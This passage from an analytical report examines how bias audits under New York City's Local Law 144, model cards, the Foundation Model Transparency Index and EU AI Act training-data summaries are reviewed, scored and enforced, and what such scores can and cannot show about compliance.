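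All 32 companies came from lists, published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), of employers known to have posted a notice or audit. The comparison therefore shows that the department overlooked problems in documents anyone could read, but it gives no information about employers that had posted nothing. The 17 potential violations also don't show that half of the companies broke the law, because one company can account for several and nobody had established that they were actual violations.

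According to DLA Piper, the auditors said the reviews were weak because the department had not followed its own procedures. The department did not use its formal workbook for such investigations or consult the city's technology office about potential violations.

The auditors also tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general information line, and posing as members of the public with complaints about automated hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department (9 of 12, according to the blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department received two complaints in two years, according to the same post.

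Twelve calls are too few to estimate the share of misdirected calls precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. But even if three quarters of real complaints were misdirected, the two received would mean that only about eight were made, so misdirection alone can't explain why there were so few. A more likely explanation is that applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them.

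The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. This is a weak defence, because a department that waits for complaints and receives two would see little evidence however many employers were breaking the law. It treats the small number of complaints as a sign of compliance, which is the opposite mistake to a researcher counting every missing audit as a violation.

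The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how to file a complaint, track complaints from start to finish, consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could reveal how much weight an employer gives to a score. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had identified, although it said it might look at some.

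Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which covers his first ten months, reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech last autumn, Levine also emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

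It is less clear that enforcement of this law has increased. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement as quiet and warned employers not to mistake that for low risk. Much of the department's recent work concerns other matters, such as personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### What a posted audit proves

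A posted audit proves much less than it seems to. Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and type of position.

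Three quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the law allows when there is too little historical data. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the rest. Some of the test data had little connection to hiring. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another test data set produced identical selection rates for every group.

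Historical data can be uninformative too, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington about tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures and probably drew on the same analyses. A job seeker reading such a report often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted it. For tools that produce scores, the audits compare how often each group scores above the median. An employer that advances only the top tenth could have much larger disparities than the audit shows.

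The two studies report very different rates of disparity, and much of the gap arises because one rate is a share of impact ratios and the other a share of audits. In Wright's sample, 9 of 386 impact ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The samples also differ, but Wright's 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios were low and these were scattered at random, about half of all reports would contain at least one. Both figures can therefore be accurate, and employers and critics are each likely to quote the one that suits them.

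Missing information about applicants is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more of these applicants than of those with complete information. Auditors leave them out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates for each group:

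selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

Here *x* is the number of people whose group is unknown. The lower limit is the value if all of them belonged to the group in question and the tool rejected every one. The upper limit is the value if they all belonged to it and the tool selected every one. Suppose 45 of 100 known applicants from a group advanced, the most selected group had a selection rate of 0.5, and another 50 applicants' group is unknown. The published impact ratio would be 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, but the true one could be from 0.6 to 1.27.

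On these assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Many published ratios above 0.8 are therefore weak evidence that a tool doesn't discriminate, though neither percentage measures how many tools do.

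Some audits also did not follow the law's instructions. More than half of all audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers could not find this date in 86% of audits. An outsider can establish failures like these from the document alone.

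The problem of scope also arises when checking whether employers renew their audits every year. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other organisations may have missed the deadline, stopped using the tool or posted the new report elsewhere. Some organisations replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. They left one report out of their data because it disappeared from the website before they had properly preserved it.

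## What do reviews of model cards and transparency reports measure?

A completeness review checks a document for each item on a list and usually adds up the results into a score. Gerchick and colleagues did something similar when they checked New York's bias audits for a required date. Researchers have mainly reviewed model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training, tests and limits, and the longer transparency reports of large developers. The score measures how much of the list a reader can find in the document. Whether it also relates to compliance depends on where the list came from.

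### From a standard to a score

Reviewers first break a standard into items that a reader can mark as present or absent. An item such as "gives the size of the training data" is easier to mark consistently than "describes the training data". The standard can be a law, a professional guideline or what developers usually write. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) considered three earlier studies of model cards and found that none had compared the cards with AI guidelines. Studies without that comparison can show what developers tend to leave out, but they can't establish which of those items should have been included.

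Reviewers also have to decide what counts as evidence, including whether to accept a blog post or only the card itself, and whether "we tested for bias" is enough without the results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored large AI developers since 2023, generally awards a point to a developer that lacks a piece of information, such as the energy used in training, if the developer says so and names the company that has it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that they adopted this rule partly after talking to companies. A regulator enforcing a duty to report energy use might not accept such an answer.

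Each item then needs a weight, and the weights can decide who comes out ahead. Suppose two developers publish the following.

| Item | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Input and output types | Yes | Yes |
| Training hardware | Yes | No |
| Software used | Yes | No |
| Energy use | Yes | No |
| Licence | Yes | No |
| Bias tests | Yes | No |
| Jailbreak tests | No | Yes |
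| Hallucination tests | No | Yes |
| Child-safety tests | No | Yes |
| **Score if all items count equally** | **7 of 10 (70%)** | **5 of 10 (50%)** |
| **Score if the four kinds of test count triple** | **9 of 18 (50%)** | **11 of 18 (61%)** |

Developer B scores higher than Developer A once a test counts for more than twice as much as a technical item. Even equal weights assume that the licence matters as much as child safety, so no choice of weights is neutral. Reviewers who publish the result for every item at least let readers apply their own weights.

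Weights can also affect which gaps look largest. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang's *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives safety evaluations and critical risks 45% of the score and energy use 1%. The 50 models it scored lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth 4 points per model, so the maximum loss on each was 200. Red-teaming results, which come from experts trying to make a model misbehave, are worth 1 point per model. Even if all 50 models had left them out, the loss would have been 50 points, less than half the loss for child safety.

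### Model cards and dataset cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest early review of model cards, is now mostly of historical interest. It examined 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords, such as "CO2" for a section on environmental impact.

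| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Some of these figures are weak evidence of careful documentation. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appear to have come from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. Without those 542, the rate would be 0.3%. The tools' figures may well be accurate, but they don't show that developers had thought about emissions. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model is "not intended for production". A keyword search counts a section that contains only a disclaimer the same as one that carefully describes where the model fails.

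Keyword searches also miss sections with unexpected titles. In a later sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Liang's program may therefore have missed some evaluation sections because they had other names.

Mamirov and colleagues rated their 100 cards on 11 categories, marking each as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% bias, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, which concerns how a model reaches its outputs. These results don't show that cards have improved since 2022, when 15.4% had an evaluation section, because the samples and criteria were different.

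The 11 categories were ones that kept recurring in the model cards. Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, was a baseline for a separate weighted framework that Mamirov's team ran on 50 models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, however, describe the category analysis as scoring the cards against Annex IV.

Dataset cards are the equivalent documents for training and test data. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, counted a card as following Hugging Face's guidelines only if all five recommended sections had content. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% met this standard, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Georgia Kapitsaki's 2026 study instead used Article 10 of the AI Act, which governs the data behind high-risk systems. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, Kapitsaki analysed 11,682 popular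 dataset cards and found that 3.47% described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

These figures are not compliance rates, because Article 10 and Annex IV concern high-risk systems and neither applies yet. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nobody has shown that most of the reviewed repositories are high-risk systems or belong to one. Even for a high-risk system, a gap in a card is not a breach, because the Act requires the provider to have the documentation ready for the authorities, not to post it on Hugging Face. Still, the low figures mean that anyone who plans to build a high-risk system on public datasets will probably have to find out for themselves where the data came from.

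### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index covers far fewer organisations than these studies, but in much more depth. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use. They include the name of the company's web crawler and its five largest government contracts. Most go well beyond what any law requires a company to publish.

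Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted a report on their flagship model, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 pairs of scores. The researchers don't report Cohen's kappa. If each scorer awarded about 31% of the points, which was roughly the average at that stage, they would have agreed 57% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.75.

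Companies could contest their scores and had a week to send a first response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average score of 40.69. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

Involving companies in the scoring is a good way to catch disclosures that the researchers missed, but it mostly corrects scores that are too low, since a company has little reason to report a point it did not deserve. It also rewards participation, as companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could publish new information in the reports. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing and other resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Wan and colleagues tried to separate openness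 from participation by looking at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. Companies that wrote reports still averaged more points on these (4.6 out of 6, against 3.5 for the others), so they seem to be more open in general, though by less than the full scores suggest.

Small differences in total score mean little. The scorers initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, and the paper gives Anthropic's total as 43 in one place and 46 in another. Companies with similar totals can also have different practices. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but Google earned ten points that Amazon missed and missed eight that Amazon earned.

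| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7) and researchers (6) | 41 | 95 |

The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises this by saying that transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year". There is some truth in this, but the averages can't show how much.

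Much of the 2024 rise came from the change in procedure. Once companies were writing the reports, they made new information public for an average of 16.6 indicators each. Readers benefited, but the increase shows what companies will disclose when asked, which the 2023 edition did not measure.

The team rewrote the list of indicators for 2025, keeping nine unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. Many of the changes made points harder to earn. Companies used to earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. They now have to list the capabilities they specifically optimised in the later stages of training, so a company that repeated its 2024 answer word for word could lose the point. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said that the indicators would be adjusted as the industry changed. This is reasonable, since a list from 2023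 would have nothing on AI agents, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare.

The set of companies changed too. The 2025 edition was the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and these four averaged about 21 points. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of them, which fell by an average of about 6 points, a third of the headline figure. The ninth, AI21 Labs, fell slightly. The changes varied widely, with IBM gaining 31 points and Mistral losing 37. Mistral's flagship had changed from an open model to a closed one, and the company did not write its own report for the 2025 edition.

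The best evidence of a decline comes from individual disclosures. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same information for its new flagship model. Changes in scoring can't explain these omissions, but so few examples can't show how large the overall decline was.

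### Scoring by language model

Reading documents by hand is slow, so researchers have started using language models to do it. Mamirov and colleagues' system searches the web for evidence on each item, gives the results to three language models and takes the majority verdict. Running it on 50 models cost less than $3. But the paper reports no comparison with human raters, so readers can't tell how often the verdicts are right.

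Agreement between models can't replace that comparison, because all three models read the same search results. If the search misses a safety report, all three will mark it as absent. If each model made mistakes 10% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, but mistakes caused by a shared search are not independent.

The scores also differ widely from the Index's. xAI gets about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas* but 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Index. The *Atlas*'s greater weight on safety can't fully explain the gap, because xAI earned nothing on the Index's indicators for risks or for safeguards applied to the model itself. The Index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov's team also reviewed documentation for the newer Grok 4.1, and the two projects asked different questions and accepted different evidence. The automated scoring may also have been too generous.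 Without a sample of scores checked by people, readers can't tell how much each of these factors matters.

Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent with people at finding information, but not at scoring it. The agent and the researchers searched separately for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent missed information that the researchers had found for 8 indicators per company, but found more than they had for 13. It was better at finding facts scattered across many pages, such as usage policies, and worse at reading long technical documents closely. The researchers' errors were mostly omissions. The agent also missed information, and it returned material that looked relevant but often took an expert to recognize as irrelevant.

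The comparison was not blind, because the team's own members judged which side had found more. The agent ran on Claude 4, and agents running on newer models would probably do better. Still, the result is as much a reason for caution about manual searches as about automated ones. If specialists searching for 100 indicators overlook something on 13 of them, other reviews that rely on a single manual search have probably recorded many existing disclosures as missing.

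Language models can also misapply the items. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used them to judge whether chatbots' answers followed developers' published rules. Under one of OpenAI's rules, a model should help prevent imminent harm, but give only generic advice and include a disclaimer. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. The study scored chatbots' answers, not documents, but a language model reviewing model cards could just as easily reject a good disclosure because it doesn't match the item's wording.

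How accurate the scoring needs to be depends on its purpose. For finding pages that a person will then read, an agent like the one Wan's team used is already good enough. Estimating a rate across thousands of documents is more demanding, especially when disclosures are rare. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the disclosures that exist and wrongly reports one in 10% of the documents that have none. If half of all documents contain the disclosure, the errors cancel out and the model reports 50%. If only 5% do, it reports 14%, almost three times the true figure. Researchers can correct for this if people have coded a random sample and measured both error rates:

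true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. The error rates have to come from the same kind of document and the same item, since a model that reliably detects a licence may be poor at detecting a bias test. The correction only works for groups, not individual companies, so a person should check before anyone names a company as having left something out.

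### Long documents and false ones

The main objection to completeness reviews is that they reward length and can't detect lies. The evidence that they reward length is mixed. Liang and colleagues found that the cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, against 191 for all cards, and that almost every section appeared more often in them. A longer document is more likely to mention a given item. But a review like the Index gives one point per item and defines each item strictly, so writing more about the same item doesn't raise the score.

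More seriously, a developer can raise its score without revealing much. As an experiment, Liang's team added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The models would then have scored much higher in a completeness review, even though their developers had disclosed nothing new. The cards may still have helped users by putting information in one place. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one of the two batches of models, but in the other they did not rise more than for similar models without new cards.

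The second part of the objection is correct. IBM reported to the Index that its model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. It earned the point for stating the cost, and would have earned it for a plausible false figure too. Reviewers can reduce the problem by including items that make other claims checkable. For example, the Index gives credit for publishing the code and prompts needed to repeat a company's tests. Twelve of the 13 companies earned points for publishing evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released enough for outsiders to repeat them. Only IBM did so for its tests of risks, and no company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

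Defenders of completeness reviews can argue that the reviews are useful even if they don't detect false statements, because a missing item can be informative. How informative it is depends on whether a rule requires the item. No law requires AI companies to publish an organisation chart of the teams behind a model, so a company that fails that indicator has only declined a request. If a law requires the item in a public document and clearly applies to the organisation, its absence is evidence of a breach, whether or not the rest of the document is true. The finding is also hard to dispute, because the organisation would have to show where the item appears.

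Some of the Index's indicators are moving from the first group to the second. Wan and colleagues matched their questions about training data to the template for the public summary that the AI Act requires from GPAI providers. Training data has been one of the least transparent areas in every edition. In 2025, companies earned an average of 15% of the points for basic properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none.

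## Have developers published the training-data summaries the law requires?

Many GPAI providers have now published the summary required by Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, but the largest developers' summaries usually omit information that the official form requires. Researchers who searched in January 2026 found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, all six had published at least one.

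### What the template asks for

The European Commission published a six-page, three-part template for the summaries in July 2025. Providers of free and open-source models have to fill it in too, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

In the opening part, the provider identifies itself and the model and describes the training data as a whole, including its languages and approximate size. For text, the provider chooses one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The bands no longer separate models well. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the same top band as SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face.

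The middle part covers sources. The provider lists the large public datasets it used and says whether it also used licensed data, data from its own users or text generated by AI. A provider that ran crawlers has to name them, describe how they behave and give the period of collection. It also has to list the top 10% of domain names by volume of content scraped, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). A publisher could use the list to see whether its site was a major source, and the crawler's name to block future visits. In the last part, the provider explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

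The form mostly requires providers to state whether they used a type of source, and seldom how much of it they used. Maynard points out that a company that trained almost entirely on licensed data ticks the same box as one that licensed a single dataset.

The Act itself requires only that the summary be "sufficiently detailed". Developers and their critics can both find support in Recital 107, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while taking account of trade secrets.

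### Scoring a summary

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into a completeness review with 242 questions, which they call metrics. Seven of the review's eight sections follow the template, and the eighth covers the document itself, such as whether it is easy to find and has a version number.

Each question also belongs to one of six quality dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. The scorer gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each question and multiplies this by a weight from 1 to 25. Giving the date of the latest data collection is worth 1 point, for example, and providing the list of domains is worth 25. Questions that don't apply are left out, so the score is a percentage:

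score = points earned / points available on the questions that apply

The section on crawled data for Bielik v3 11B Instruct, an open Polish language model, shows how this works. The paper's weights and percentages imply these points.

| Dimension | Points earned | Points available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 109 | 119 | 91.6% |
| Completeness | 110 | 135 | 81.5% |
| Consistency | 3 | 3 | 100% |
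| Correctness | 88 | 113 | 77.9% |
| **Transparency** | **310** | **370** | **83.8%** |
| Accessibility | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Comprehension | 53 | 78 | 67.9% |
| **Usefulness** | **53** | **103** | **51.5%** |

Four questions, worth 25 points each, cover whether the list of domains is present, accurate, easy to reach and readable. Bielik's summary got 84% for transparency, though its scores are consistent with earning none of those 100 points and losing only 10 others. A summary can therefore score well without the list of domains, which is the item publishers need most.

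The published scores also don't quite follow the method the paper describes, which is to average the dimensions. Averaging 0% and 67.9% would give Bielik 34% for the usefulness of this section, but the published score is 51.5%, which comes from adding up the points. Over the whole document, the described method would give Bielik 76% for usefulness instead of the published 71%. Adding up the points is reasonable because it stops a dimension with one question from counting as much as one with five, but anyone who follows the written instructions will get different scores.

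### From five documents to eighty

For the January search, Blankvoort and colleagues used search engines and AI search tools, and checked model repositories, legal pages and technical reports. They found four summaries, for SmolLM3, Bielik, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models and the image generator Bria 3.2. They also scored a "data summary card" for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template but was not presented as the required summary.

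The researchers have continued the search on a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. On 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained the power to impose fines, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the lab had assessed 39 summaries and that 20 were still missing. In early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded. It also listed 46 models that the lab judged to need a summary but for which it had found none.

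Dividing 80 by 126 gives 63%, and the same calculation for August gives 66%, but neither figure is a compliance rate, for several reasons. Treating them as compliance rates would suggest that compliance fell slightly while the number of summaries doubled.

The Lab counts published summaries by document but missing ones by model, and one document can cover several models. Google has published single documents for broad families of models, and the Lab lists 2 of its summaries as found and 14 as missing. Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, and has 9 found and 6 missing. If Google's two documents properly covered half of its 14 missing models, 87 of the 126 entries (69%) would have a summary.

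The Lab has also changed how it counts related models. In August it was unsure whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol needed its own summary, because OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol might be based on Luna. The Lab planned to count such models separately in future, and by December it listed Sol as missing a summary. This change may account for some of the rise from 20 missing summaries to 46.

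The 80 summaries include at least twelve that were not yet due, for Microsoft models released before August 2025, such as Phi-1 from 2023. The deadline for those is August 2027. Without these twelve, the share would be 68 of 114, or 60%.

The list of missing summaries is incomplete too. It contains no Chinese models, although the Lab complained in August that it had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The Lab named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Moonshot among the companies with recent releases. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, is on neither list.

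A summary published months late also counts as found. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and the researchers found no summary for it in January, so the one now listed can't have met the requirement to publish by launch. "Missing" means only that the researchers didn't find a document. They came across the pages where Google, Anthropic and Mistral keep their summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The Commission keeps no central register they could check.

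The list is more useful for checking individual models than for estimating an overall rate. If a clearly new model came out after August 2025 and its provider's website has no summary for it, the provider should explain why.

### Open projects and large developers

The Lab's grades in early December, for a selection of providers, were as follows.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
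|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The open projects did much better. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This is a fair point about effort, but the comparison favours the open projects because many of them used fewer kinds of data. Apertus and SmolLM3, for example, did not use their own crawlers, commercially licensed data or user data. A provider that answers "no" when asked about these sources has little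 else to fill in and can score 100% on the whole section, while one that answers "yes" to crawling faces up to 46 questions. Bria 3.2 also benefited, because its developer says it trained the model only on licensed data, and the template asks little about such data.

That can't explain everything, because the Lab also found gaps in the answers that large developers did have to give. In August it reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that Mistral had not named its crawler. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used them for that model. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries don't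 show whether it crawled Reddit.

These gaps are better evidence of a breach than a D+ grade, because anyone can check them against the template. A grade depends on many more decisions by the researchers.

One person scored each of the five summaries in the paper, and a second person then went through the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the second person saw the first one's scores.

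The researchers also counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers that volunteer more. In the section on crawled data, optional comments carry up to 100 of the 566 possible points. A provider that fills in every compulsory field and nothing else can therefore lose points while obeying the law.

The correctness scores are even weaker. One question is whether the provider used all the crawlers it listed, which outsiders usually can't know, yet Bielik seems to have earned full marks on it. A high correctness score probably means that the scorers noticed no errors.

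Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the framework with copyright holders, other affected groups or the AI Office. The weights and grade boundaries reflect their own reading of "sufficiently detailed". The grades can be used to compare summaries of models trained on similar sources, but they don't show whether a summary meets the legal minimum, because no court or regulator has said which grade would be enough.

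### What developers and the AI Office have said

Before they used the template, large developers described their training data in about a paragraph of ordinary text. In December 2025, Open Future, a European think tank, quoted the passages for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in full. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's data included public information from the internet and information from third parties, users and human trainers. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for GPAI providers, which committed them to publishing the summaries.

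According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. By then the template had been public for about six months. Open Future suspected that companies were waiting for someone else to go first, and thought they might not want to reveal that they had all trained on much the same data, namely everything publicly available. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points to copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason to say as little as possible. These explanations are plausible, but they are outsiders' guesses about motives.

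Shortly before enforcement began, Maynard suggested that a missing summary might reflect a model's age rather than a refusal to comply, because summaries for models released before August 2025 are not yet due. That explanation works for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duty took effect, or for Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3, which followed later that year. Anthropic's Fable 5, one of Maynard's examples of a model without a summary, also came out after the cut-off.

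A provider could instead argue that a new version is only an update of an older model. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might call versions numbered "4.5" or "3.1" updates in order to extend the grace period. Outsiders would find this hard to disprove because they don't know how much further training a new version received.

The European Commission was questioning large developers' compliance in January, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. On 24 August the AI Office began formally asking GPAI providers for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the Office is now investigating whether providers are complying with the duty to publish summaries.

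According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a model's training data included a particular work. Copyright holders have to prove in court that their work was used.

### Why the number of summaries rose

New releases account for part of the rise from 5 documents to 80, since each new model normally needs a summary. Google and Mistral also added summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, which were already available with only a paragraph on their training data.

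Publicity may have helped, but if so, it seems to have worked slowly. Euractiv covered the missing summaries in January and March, and Blankvoort and colleagues published their criticism in March. Yet some time before August, Maynard counted completed templates for only eleven models from seven providers. The Lab found 39 summaries on 7 August. Some of that jump reflects more thorough searching, because Maynard was working alone and could have missed the pages that the Lab found only by accident. Still, the timing suggests that the prospect of fines had a large effect. Maynard gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

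The Chinese companies ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent joined the list between August and December. The AI Office sent its requests in the same period, but the recipients' names are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the requests prompted the new summaries. Microsoft's summaries for its old Phi models need another explanation, because nobody could fine it before August 2027 for omitting them. It may have been preparing for that deadline.

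### California's looser requirement

California's AB 2013 has similar requirements but no official form. It lists twelve items for a developer's "high-level summary" of its training data, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material and, according to Goodwin (2026), when the developer collected the data and first used it. The law doesn't define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

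The vagueness was partly a compromise. After industry groups objected, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*).

Shen and colleagues then compared what three companies posted when the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI published a short document that named broad types of source. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It did acknowledge that its datasets may include copyrighted material and some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item. None of the three documents was specific enough for people to find out whether a company had used their work or personal data.

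The paper explains this with three gaps. A specification gap exists when the required information doesn't serve the law's purpose. For example, a statement that the data may include copyrighted works doesn't tell an author whether a developer used a particular book. The author would need a way to search the dataset. An enforcement gap exists when nobody ensures that disclosures are accurate, and an impact gap exists when accurate disclosures don't change what developers do or what the public understands.

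xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. The company also argued that the law doesn't explain how the information would help consumers, so the real beneficiaries would be competitors. Its critics partly agree about the consumers, but most conclude that the law should require more. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing, according to Orr.

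In October, Orr still found the disclosures vague. Orr also doubts that longer lists of contents would be enough, because they wouldn't explain why a developer chose some data and rejected other data. Neither Orr nor Shen and colleagues counted how many developers had posted a disclosure, so their work gives no observed compliance rate for AB 2013. A reviewer could check whether a disclosure covers all twelve items, but because "high-level" is undefined, one vague sentence on each might pass. Anthropic's disclosure was the most detailed of the three in California, yet its EU summaries get C or C+ for transparency. The documents and the scorers differ, but this fits the impression that the EU template requires more.

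### Checking claims about crawlers

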